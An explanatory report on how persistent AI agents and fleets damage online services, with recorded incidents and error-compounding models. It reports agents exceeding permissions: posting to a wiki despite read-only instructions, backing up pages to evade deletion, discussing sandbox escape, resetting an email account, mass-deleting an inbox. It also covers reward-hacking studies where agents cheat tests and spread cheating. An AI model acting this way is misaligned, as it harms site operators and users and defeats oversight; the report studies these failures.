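# How AI agents that run at scale and without pause can damage online systems by accident

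## What is a continuously running AI agent, and what can it damage?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with software tools and reading the result. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can stop it. Some agents now work for hours or days without anyone restarting them. An operator can also run a fleet, meaning many agents at once, often copies of the same model.

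Online, AI agents mostly do what people do, such as loading pages, filling in forms, sending messages and editing records, but they do much more of it. A person who misunderstands an instruction makes a handful of bad edits in an afternoon before a colleague complains or the working day ends. An agent with the same misunderstanding can carry on all night, and a fleet can do so several hundred times over. A runaway is an agent or fleet that keeps acting after its actions have stopped serving the task, or at a volume its operator did not intend. It usually harms a shared resource, meaning a service, a data store or a group of people whose limited capacity many users depend on.

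### The agent loop

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a web page, and between one output and the next it does nothing at all. A second program, the scaffold, makes an agent out of it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the scaffold gives the model tools and manages the interaction loop. (METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.)

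Suppose an operator wants an agent to fill in missing opening hours for museums on a public wiki. The scaffold sends the model a block of text with the goal, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as opening a page or saving an edit. The model responds with a short text specifying one tool and how to use it, in this case to open a museum's website. The scaffold opens the page, adds its contents to the session record and sends the whole record back to the model. The model then outputs a wiki edit, the scaffold saves it and reports the result, and the next round begins with the next museum.

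The loop ends when the model produces an output that calls for no further action, normally a message that the work is finished, or when the scaffold reaches a preset limit. METR's tests, for instance, cap the time and the amount of text that a model may use in each run. Without a limit, the loop continues until the model produces an output that ends it.

### Four forms of persistence

An agent is persistent if it continues or resumes work without a person restarting it. The simplest form of persistence is one long session. Goldman (2026) reported in February, in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, that tools such as OpenClaw, open-source agent software that people can run on their own computers, could run for hours at a time. One enthusiast she quotes woke up to eight hours of finished work. Other early users told her they spent those hours checking logs.

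An agent can also stay idle most of the time and start on a schedule. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how this works in OpenClaw, the software they used to run six agents around the clock for two weeks in February 2026. Every 30 minutes, by default, a "heartbeat" starts a turn of the loop and prompts the model to go through a checklist. If nothing needs doing, the model returns a fixed reply, which the software discards without showing it to anyone. Separate scheduled jobs run at set times, such as a briefing at seven each morning. The agent can edit the checklist itself, so a task it adds once can come up 48 times a day until something removes it.

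Closing a session does not necessarily end an agent's task, because the agent can save notes for later sessions. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the software compresses the record of a session when it grows too long. Before compressing it, OpenClaw prompts the model to save anything important to a curated long-term memory file and a daily log. A later session can read those files and continue the work, but it will also pick up any mistakes in them.

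A fleet of agents can run for weeks even if each agent runs for only twenty minutes. A supervising program assigns the work, and when an agent finishes, crashes or reaches its limit, the program starts another in its place. If somebody stops a misbehaving agent, the program may treat that as a crash and start a replacement.

In an experiment with the models of early 2026, the agents that Shapira and colleagues ran very rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue goals on their own. They mostly went back to their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, and many scheduled jobs failed to run until a software update on 10 February. Large companies have since begun to sell continuously running agents as finished products.

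### How long agents work, and how many people run them

The best-known figures on long tasks, METR's time horizons, are based on how long tasks take people, though readers often mistake them for how long models run. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half, so a model with a ten-hour horizon has about an even chance at a task that takes a human expert ten hours. The model may need far less time, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR does not publish the running times because they vary too much with the set-up and with the company that hosts the model.

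*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

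These numbers are rough. In a note on the measure's limits, one of its main authors gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 (METR, 2026). The same note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, which is how some agents use websites. Some doublings also represent a larger gain than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty does rise with the time people need, so the recent growth is probably real.

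An agent can do damage by volume without a long time horizon, though. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, an agent that sends the same faulty request all night is repeating a very short task, which a model with a horizon of a few minutes could do. Longer horizons matter indirectly, because people have more reason to leave an agent unsupervised when it can finish more work on its own.

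Many people now run such agents through consumer products. In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises their use for "ongoing responsibilities", such as watching several websites for apartments that fit a budget. At the launch, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that one user would soon be able to control several Dots. Cost has limited the use of such agents, but it is becoming less of a limit. Forlini reports that one of OpenAI's newer models does demanding everyday tasks for about a seventh of what its earlier top model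 cost.

Meta released a rival agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) likewise presents it as an agent that acts "proactively". Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that within six weeks more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). If one in a hundred of those roughly 2.5 million daily users asked Muse to watch the same rental site, and each agent checked it every half hour, as OpenClaw's would by default, the site would receive 1.2 million extra visits a day even if every agent worked correctly. Meta may well have chosen a different interval, so this figure only indicates the scale.

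Muse users shopped so much in the first week that Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise its credit limits. Zuckerberg said the volumes were "above what any of us expected". Nothing broke, but limits designed for smaller volumes proved too low within days.

### What happens at the other end

When an agent opens a page, its software sends a request, which is a short message asking a server, the computer behind the site, to return or change something. The site's operator is the person or organisation that maintains the service. Many services can be reached through both an ordinary website and an API, an interface through which programs, rather than people, request data or actions. Agents can use both, and how much they use each may change. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a customer's agent deal directly with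 a shop's agent.

Software that sends a request to a server waits a set period for an answer, often some seconds, and then gives up. Engineers call this a timeout. A timeout does not show whether the request never arrived or the server did the work and was slow to reply. If the software sends the request again, which is called a retry, the server may do the same job twice. Repeating a page view wastes a little computing, but repeating an edit or an order can leave a duplicate unless the service can recognise repeats.

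Many services set a rate limit, a cap on how many requests or actions a client may make in a given time, to protect themselves from overload. A client that exceeds the limit usually gets a reply with the code 429, "too many requests", sometimes with the number of seconds to wait. A conventional program then does whatever its programmer decided beforehand. An agent's scaffold may also follow a fixed rule, or it may pass the code to the model as one more result, in which case the next action depends on the model's output. Because a rate limit applies to each client separately, a thousand clients that each stay within it can still send more requests in total than the server can handle.

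### Four kinds of damage

The most visible damage is lost availability. An overloaded server responds slowly or not at all, so everyone who depends on it has to wait. This happened during an outage of Wikidata, the open database of facts that Wikipedia draws on.

An agent can damage content while the service stays up. It may corrupt the content, for example by writing the wrong opening hours into hundreds of museum entries, or merely clutter it with duplicates and needless messages. In a small case that Shapira and colleagues saw, an owner told an agent something like "check your email and respond when appropriate", and it kept answering emails it had already answered because nothing in the instruction defined when it was done. A single reply would have been fine, and clutter often consists of items that look acceptable one at a time.

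Continuously running agents can also cause financial damage. The agent's operator pays for every turn of the loop, and the site's operator pays for the computing and network traffic that each request uses. They may not notice the expense until the bill arrives. Agents with access to a payment account can also spend money directly. The average purchase through Muse exceeds $200, so even a few duplicate orders would typically cost hundreds of dollars.

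Finally, people have to repair the damage. Shapira and colleagues spent several days revising the agent's instructions to stop the repeated emails. They first told it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and in the end restricted it to unread messages. Larger numbers of actions take much longer to review. An agent that saves an edit every ten seconds for eight hours makes 2,880 edits, which would take a person 48 hours to check at one minute each. Reversing the edits in bulk is quicker, but it also removes any good ones. On a site that volunteers maintain, this labour doesn't appear in any budget, so it is the easiest of these harms to overlook.

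### Attacks and single commands

A denial-of-service attack also floods a server with requests, and from the server's side it can look much like a runaway agent. The two differ in intent. An attacker wants the outage and looks for another route when the site's operator blocks one. A runaway agent's operator generally doesn't want an outage and will stop the agent once someone reaches them. Intent also affects how to read the evidence. Shapira and colleagues recorded denial-of-service conditions, but they had invited twenty researchers to try to break the agents, and some of these deliberately tried to exhaust resources. They set out to show that such failures can occur and did not estimate how often they do. The repeated emails are better evidence of accident, since they followed from an ordinary instruction.

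A single destructive command, such as deleting a company's database, can do damage without scale or persistence. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher pressed an agent to delete one confidential email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking for confirmation, it reset its email account. That single action made it lose access to its mail.

Some incidents fall in between. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had tried out an OpenClaw agent for weeks on a test inbox. When she let it into her real one, it lost her instruction to ask before acting and began deleting everything. Goldman quotes her saying that she had to run to the computer to stop it. The deletions were evidently slow enough for her to interrupt, so the loss grew as the agent kept running. A confirmation step built into the software, unlike an instruction the agent could lose, would probably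 have saved her inbox. It would do much less against a runaway agent that sends page requests or makes small edits, since a person would have little reason to refuse any single one.

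## What damage has been recorded so far?

Most of the recorded damage dates from May to July 2026 and comes from agents that OpenAI was training or testing. Much of it became public only that autumn, after outside researchers and site operators searched for it.

### DseWiki, May to July 2026

DseWiki is a 25-year-old wiki for German-speaking software developers. News reports usually place it in Germany, but *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces it to Graz, Austria. Anyone could edit the wiki, but ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents then made nearly 17,000 edits in less than six weeks.

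OpenAI had given these agents demanding research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post anything, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The agents posted messages anyway, and Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, infers from these messages that the tasks had a time limit and that the agents were leaving answers for one another to finish in time.

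Willison's timeline draws on a report by the Nightingale collective, the independent researchers who discovered the edits. The agents first tried to edit wikis on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator removed what looked like spam. The heaviest editing started on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, or roughly one every 45 seconds, day and night. At its earlier pace, the wiki would have taken 6,500 years to receive that many. The editing stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

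Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent tens of hours on the clean-up, but deleted only about 100 pages a day while some 400 new ones appeared. From 19 June the deletions also made the problem worse, because agents started saving backup copies of pages likely to be deleted next. The wiki's maintainers have since closed it to open editing. Few readers can have missed anything on so quiet a site, so the main losses were a volunteer's time and open editing, which had worked for 25 years.

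Published totals range from Cornelißen's 13,400 posts to about 18,000, apparently because some count edits and others count messages. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) uses the higher figure and adds that the messages carried 3,700 different names, which the agents had given themselves, or about five messages per name. An agent may have used several names, or several agents may have shared one, so 3,700 is not a count of agents. Still, the low average suggests that the volume of messages came more from the large number of agents than from a few stuck in a loop.

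The first clues to who ran the agents were weak. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. ICT Business reports that 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses heavily, as do many other companies. The wiki's visitor records provided better evidence. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visits connected with known OpenAI web addresses. The researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had found the wiki and shut the agents down.

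OpenAI confirmed on 5 September, the day after Reuters broke the story, that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. It disputes that the agents were hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

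It is still unclear when OpenAI found out, and its statement gave no date. Unnamed employees told Reuters that the company had known for weeks and kept quiet, and that its legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged one. If the researchers read the visitor records correctly, somebody at the company knew in June. The European Commission has confirmed that it received an incident report about the wiki, but would not tell reporters when. The moderator had been deleting pages since 2 June without any way of knowing whose they were. The wider public did not notice until late August, though The Next Web writes that nobody at all noticed before then.

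The damage to DseWiki was only partly accidental. The agents wrote to a site they were not meant to write to, and they carried on when the moderator deleted their pages. Business Today also mentions messages about tampering with the site, which goes beyond careless overuse. But most of the harm seems to have come from the number of posts. There were thousands, each with little more than an answer or a link, and dealing with ten of them would have taken the moderator a few minutes.

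### OpenAI's package store, July 2026

Two days after the last edits on DseWiki, OpenAI's agents brought down the company's internal package store, Artifactory, which holds ready-made software components that programs download when they need them. Many of OpenAI's test environments depended on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the outage began on 4 July and attributes it to "sustained high-volume agent activity". The company opened a security incident the next day and had rebuilt the store by 8 July.

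OpenAI is describing its own agents on its own server, so there is no doubt about who ran the agents. But in its summary, the company does not say how many requests they made or separate ordinary downloads from their other uses of the store, which included leaving notes for one another. An outsider cannot tell whether the store failed under a very large number of normal requests or a smaller number of unusual ones. For anyone who runs a similar service, more capacity would help in the first case but might not in the second.

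The harm stayed mostly inside the company. OpenAI says that its products and customers' data were unaffected, so the outage presumably delayed only its own researchers and made work for the engineers who repaired the damage. It was easier to deal with than the flood on DseWiki because OpenAI ran both the agents and the server and could stop both, while the moderator in Graz could only delete pages.

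OpenAI published the account mainly to explain a break-in later that month at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The break-in depended on what particular agents managed to get into, whereas the outage of 4 July required only a lot of activity over a long enough time.

### Wikimedia's findings, October 2026

After reading the reports about DseWiki and similar cases, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems for OpenAI's agents. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, published the results on 5 October. Her statement, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), describes heavy automated reading, unapproved edits and some failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool.

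The agents read far more than they did anything else. They made millions of requests to Wikimedia's public APIs and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and on Wikimedia Commons, a collection of freely usable images and other media. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches the database to answer each one.

It is hard to judge strain from totals like these without knowing the period they cover. Three million requests spread evenly over three months come to about one every 2.6 seconds, which would barely affect a large site. In a single day, they would come to about 35 a second. The agents also added to a load that was already growing. Well before this, in 2025, Wikimedia had reported that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024.

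Wikimedia says the traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the query service in May. OpenAI told a Russian state news agency that it had so far found no confirmation of a link, according to RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is going through 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records of its agents' activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Neither side has published request counts for the hours around the outage, so the agents' share in it is unknown.

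The edits did much less harm than those on DseWiki. Nearly all were tests in "sandbox" practice areas, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and Wikimedia considers those potentially malicious. Wikipedia allows automated editing if the operator discloses the bot and the community approves it, but nobody had asked for approval. Wikimedia has published a list of the edits, so anyone can check that part of its findings.

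Who operated the agents is less certain than some headlines imply. Wikimedia wrote that it "believe[s]" OpenAI did, and it listed the difficulty of attributing such activity among its concerns. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) calls them OpenAI's agents without that hedge. OpenAI did not answer Greig's questions for *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026). Its reply to the Russian agency addressed only the outage, so it neither confirmed nor denied the edits or the rest of the traffic. Wikimedia is probably right, given what OpenAI has admitted about other wikis in the same months.

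The foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised its data or systems. Its complaint is mostly about money and work. Deckelmann wrote that Wikimedia is "already paying" for the increased activity, though she gave no sum, and that volunteer editors and security staff have to find and undo whatever agents leave behind. The investigation added to this work. Wikimedia has staff who can search server records for months-old traffic, but Greig notes that it warned many other sites have neither the people nor the money to do this.

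### Smaller cases

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers began searching the web for other traces after the DseWiki story and kept finding them. Within five days they had listed at least a dozen more sites. The largest number on the list comes from Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, where a public statistics page showed that agents had requested one campus news page tens of thousands of times. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) credits the find to Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer.

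The requests ruined the visitor statistics for the Vanderbilt page. They also contained queries that the agents were making elsewhere and one person's access key for a crime-data service, and the statistics page put all of this in a log that anyone could read. Even a single request can leak data this way, though a large number makes the leak easier to find. There is no report that the site slowed down, and tens of thousands of page views are not many for a university's server if they arrive over days or weeks. DeGraff connected the requests to other activity that researchers attribute to OpenAI, which is reasonable evidence that they came from the company, but not confirmation. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's questions.

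Most of the other recorded cases are tiny. On a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July, mostly adding links meant to help one another with tasks. They also left a little over 100 messages on some simple text-sharing sites. This activity was too light to strain a server, and one person could clean up the chemistry wiki in an hour. The same agents could evidently leave very little on one site and make thousands of edits on another, and it isn't known why DseWiki received so many.

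Researchers also reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had scraped (automatically copied) data from the websites of more than 50 public and private organisations over six months. Greig mentions this in passing and gives no request counts, so the figure shows how widely the agents scraped but not how much load they put on any one site.

Agents run by private users have also caused trouble, on a much smaller scale. Wikipedia's editors banned one earlier in 2026. According to Gizmodo, its owner called the ban an overreaction and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who was running the agent. He also conceded that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The case is therefore weak evidence of how agents act on their own, though it is a fair example of the work a single agent can create for volunteers.

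Unsolicited email is harder to measure than edits, because each message goes to a private inbox and only the sender can see the total. In December 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI models pursue open-ended goals together, emailed strangers without being told to contact them. One recipient, the programmer Rob Pike, was furious to get a thank-you message on Christmas Day. The harm to each recipient was slight, as it was with the agent that kept answering the same emails in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. Unsolicited email would become a serious problem if millions of personal agents sent it, but there is no public evidence yet that they do.

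### Load on sites that host code

Programmers use AI agents more than most people do, so code-hosting sites are an obvious place to look for strain. The available figures are large and unreliable. According to Claw Times (2026), GitHub, the biggest such site, reported in April that agents were behind 275 million commits (saved changes to a program) a week. That number may well cover all commits on the site, including those made by people. The same article says that agents opened 17 million pull requests in March. A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into a project, and somebody usually has to review it.

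If a person spent five minutes on each of those 17 million proposals, the reviews would take 1.4 million hours for that month. The true figure is probably far lower, because many of these agents work for the project's owner, who asked for the change, and other software checks some of the results. Heavy use that people have asked for is growth, which a site's operator can plan for. Heavy use does damage when volunteers have to read proposals that nobody wanted, but the GitHub totals do not separate these from requested proposals.

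In February 2026, the Python Software Foundation closed the public wiki for Python, a widely used programming language, to new edits. It cited "excessive automated traffic" and security concerns about the wiki's old software, and later apologised for giving no warning. As with DseWiki, users lost the ability to edit. The foundation did not blame AI agents, and the traffic may have come from ordinary crawlers, so this is only a possible case of damage by agents.

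### What the record leaves out

The two cases that OpenAI has confirmed in most detail, DseWiki and the package store, both came from training or evaluation runs. The Wikimedia traffic may have the same origin. Some agents left notes about their tasks on the foundation's note-taking tool, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Such runs can easily produce floods because a company starts a great many agents at once on similar, often very hard problems, and no customer is waiting who might notice that something has gone wrong. OpenAI also says that it ran its cybersecurity evaluations with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

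The record is made up mostly of laboratory runs, so it is a poor guide to what consumer agents will do. Consumer agents have more safeguards and their tasks differ from one user to the next, so they are less likely to converge on one obscure wiki. But there are far more of them, and they keep running for as long as their owners subscribe. The record is not enough to tell which of these differences matters more.

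Damage is also more likely to be recorded if it leaves public traces. A wiki keeps a history of every edit, with a time and often an address, so outsiders could reconstruct the events on DseWiki months later. Loading a page normally leaves an entry only in the server's private log, and the Vanderbilt case came to light because the university happened to publish its statistics. A small shop or library whose site was slow for a weekend in June would most likely have blamed its hosting company. Incidents that nobody noticed are missing from the record, and there is no good way to estimate how many there were.

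OpenAI's agents may feature so prominently in the record partly because people looked for them. The volunteers started from the Hugging Face break-in and followed traces of OpenAI's agents, and Wikimedia focused its search on them too. Nobody has published a comparable search for another company's agents. The record therefore shows that OpenAI's agents caused this kind of damage, but not that they caused more of it than other companies' agents did.

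The table groups the cases by kind of damage. It rates the evidence that the harm occurred separately from the evidence that agents played a part in it.

| Case | Kind of damage | Evidence of the harm | Evidence that agents caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki, May to July 2026 | Cluttered content, a moderator's time, loss of open editing | Strong: public edit history | Strong: OpenAI confirmed it |
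| OpenAI's package store, July 2026 | Lost availability inside the company | Strong for the outage, though the load is unknown | Strong: OpenAI's own account |
| Requests and queries to Wikimedia, 2026 | Server costs, staff time | Moderate: round totals, no sum of money | Moderate: Wikimedia's belief, no confirmation |
| Partial outage of the Wikidata Query Service, May 2026 | Lost availability | Strong | Weak: a possible contribution, with no link found by OpenAI so far |
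| Edits to Wikimedia's wikis, 2026 | Clutter, mostly in test areas | Strong, but the harm was slight | Moderate: Wikimedia's belief, no confirmation |
| Vanderbilt University news page, 2026 | Distorted statistics, an exposed access key | Moderate: a public log | Moderate: outside researchers only |
| Unsolicited email, December 2025 onwards | Recipients' time | Weak: single examples, no totals | Strong: known experiments |
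| Code hosting, spring 2026 | Possibly reviewers' time | Weak: much use, no measured damage | Weak: unconfirmed figures |
| Python wiki, February 2026 | Loss of open editing | Strong | None: automated traffic of unknown origin |

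## How does a small error rate become large damage?

The expected number of harmful actions is the product of four numbers:

H = N × r × p × T

The number of harmful actions is N × r × p × T, where N is the number of agents, r is the number of actions each takes per hour, p is the share of those actions that do harm, and T is the number of hours until someone stops them. A person who makes 30 edits an hour and gets 1% of them wrong makes 1 × 30 × 0.01 × 8 = 2.4 bad edits in an eight-hour shift. A fleet of 200 agents, each making 60 edits an hour with the same error rate, makes 200 × 60 × 0.01 × 24 = 2,880 bad edits in a day.

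The agents in this example have the same error rate as the person. They make 1,200 times as many bad edits because there are 200 of them, working twice as fast for three times as long. To make as few bad edits as the person, the fleet would need an error rate of one in 120,000. The fleet also makes about 285,000 good edits that day, so an operator who looks only at percentages may be satisfied. The site's maintainers still have to deal with all the bad edits, however small their share of the total.

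| Case | N | r | p | T | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one shift | 1 | 30 | 1% | 8 | 2.4 |
| One agent, one day | 1 | 60 | 1% | 24 | 14.4 |
| 200 agents, one day | 200 | 60 | 1% | 24 | 2,880 |
| 200 agents with a tenth of the error rate | 200 | 60 | 0.1% | 24 | 288 |
| 200 agents, stopped after an hour | 200 | 60 | 1% | 1 | 120 |

The 1% is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy. A real rate can't be calculated from the recorded incidents, because the published accounts count some of the harmful actions but not the total number of actions the agents took. The error rate may also change during a run. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same tasks by models from 11 families and found that agents drift gradually and cumulatively away from the steps that usually work. It measured failed tasks, not harmful actions. But if the share of bad edits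 rose in a similar way, steadily from 1% to 3% over the day, the fleet would make 5,760 bad edits.

### Accumulation and compounding

In the formula, every error is separate, so damage accumulates, and twice the hours means twice the damage. Damage compounds when one error causes others.

Suppose each error causes R more on average. One original error then leads to R errors, which lead to R² errors, and so on. If R is below 1, the total comes to

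1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each error causes an average of 0.5 new errors (R = 0.5), every original error becomes two in total. When R is 0.9, it becomes ten, so the fleet's 2,880 bad edits become 28,800. If R is 1 or more, the total has no limit. When R is 1.1, one error becomes nearly 1,300 after fifty rounds, though in practice growth stops when the agents run out of pages, money or other agents to mislead.

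The total damage is very sensitive to R when R is close to 1. An increase from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the damage, and few operators could measure a difference that small in a trial run. Retries can also form this kind of loop, since each repeat of a failed request adds to the load that made it fail.

### Agents that build on their own mistakes

An agent that keeps notes can mislead itself. Suppose the agent filling in museum opening hours sees two museums that close on Mondays and saves a note that museums in that city close on Mondays. It applies the rule to a third museum without checking. Later, it reviews its past edits, finds three museums listed as closed on Mondays, and saves the rule again with more support than before.

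*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. Deleting the first note does not end it, because the agent can infer the same rule again from its records of the edits that the note led it to make. The evidence for this is indirect. It consists of associations between earlier and later faulty rules, and comparisons of agents with different kinds of memory. On simulated science tasks, a basic agent using the model Llama-4-Scout succeeded 9% of the time. It succeeded 20% of the time with records of its past attempts, but only 7% when it also kept the rules it had inferred from them. Saved rules did not always hurt performance, since an agent using another model, Gemma-4-31B, did better with both records and rules than with records alone.

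Wrong notes in an agent's memory can last a long time. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of one mid-sized model, and 80% of the distorted records were still there at the end of a dialogue. They raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. When the model looked for the cause without being told that its answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of these cases. In tests on 150 cases, *StateWise* (2026) found that deleting bad notes reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task.

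Such a loop can either fade out or take over. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions from a store of notes and wrote each answer back into it. In the main experiment, 90% of the notes were false at the start. Most runs ended with the store either largely cleaned up or almost wholly false, and only 3.6% of 220 runs finished in between. The outcome depended on how readily the model copied false notes. A threshold for that tendency, worked out in advance, correctly predicted the direction in 353 of 360 runs that used real facts.

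The direction usually settled within a few steps, so the timing of a correction mattered more than its size. One plausible safeguard, admitting only new notes that agreed with the existing ones, protected the false majority. The exact odds probably don't apply to working agents, because the software picked notes at random, and picking the most similar notes instead changed the rate of bad outcomes by 50 percentage points.

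### Errors that pass between agents

In a fleet, agents often read one another's work, which gives an error more ways to spread. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this with the mathematics of epidemics. In a group where every agent reads the same number of others, an error grows at first if

(chance of adopting it from one source) × (number of sources) > (chance of dropping it)

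with both chances measured per round. If agents adopt an error 10% of the time from each of four sources and drop it 20% of the time, the ratio of the two sides is 0.4/0.2 = 2, and the error spreads. If they drop it half the time, the ratio is 0.8 and it dies out. When Xie and colleagues planted a falsehood in a decentralised group of agents, the best-fitting values were 37% for adoption and only 2.5% for dropping it. The falsehood eventually reached 98% of the group.

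Misconduct can spread in the same way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy a test, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task properly. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a file of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

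Rejecting cheats did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated. The rejected code still contained a working method for passing the test. Agents also cheated without seeing an example. When the instructions for lone agents mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty file cheated.

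Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This looks like an R above 1, although the planted agent would have kept some cheating going even if R were below 1. Cheating can evidently stop spreading when the task or the agent changes. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a smaller experiment, cheating carried over to a new problem within one conversation, but it largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

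Results also differ between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. However, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models. It also reports that cheating can bring an agent more work when a system assigns tasks by past results, which would help the cheating spread.

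Other evidence suggests that this spread can be limited. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) bred ideas to spread among AI agents. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%. But such warnings only work against problems that someone has anticipated, and a wrong date or a bad search setting looks much less suspicious than a text promoting a harmful idea.

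Vaid's results concern cheating on a programming test, which does no harm to a website, but they are a good reason to distrust a value of p measured on a single agent. If a model does something harmful 7% of the time alone and 94% of the time after seeing a teammate do it, an operator who tested one agent alone would underestimate H by a factor of 13.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Errors can also coincide without causing one another. Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If their faults are independent, about ten agents fail that day, and the number is nearly always between 4 and 17. If they all share one fault, such as misreading a new date format, either none fails or all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, but somebody who can repair 50 failures a day can keep up with the independent faults and would need 20 days to recover from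 the shared one.

Most real fleets fall between these extremes, and even a weak correlation between errors matters. If 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide, then at a correlation of 0.1 the number of errors typically differs from the average of ten by about 32, compared with about 3 at a correlation of 0.

Copies of one model are likely to behave alike because they share the same learned parameters and often the same scaffold and instructions. They differ only in what they have read and in the randomness in their output. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started on a shared programming project at the same time, 18 of them each created a separate line of work with the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate,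 so they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, this produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model.

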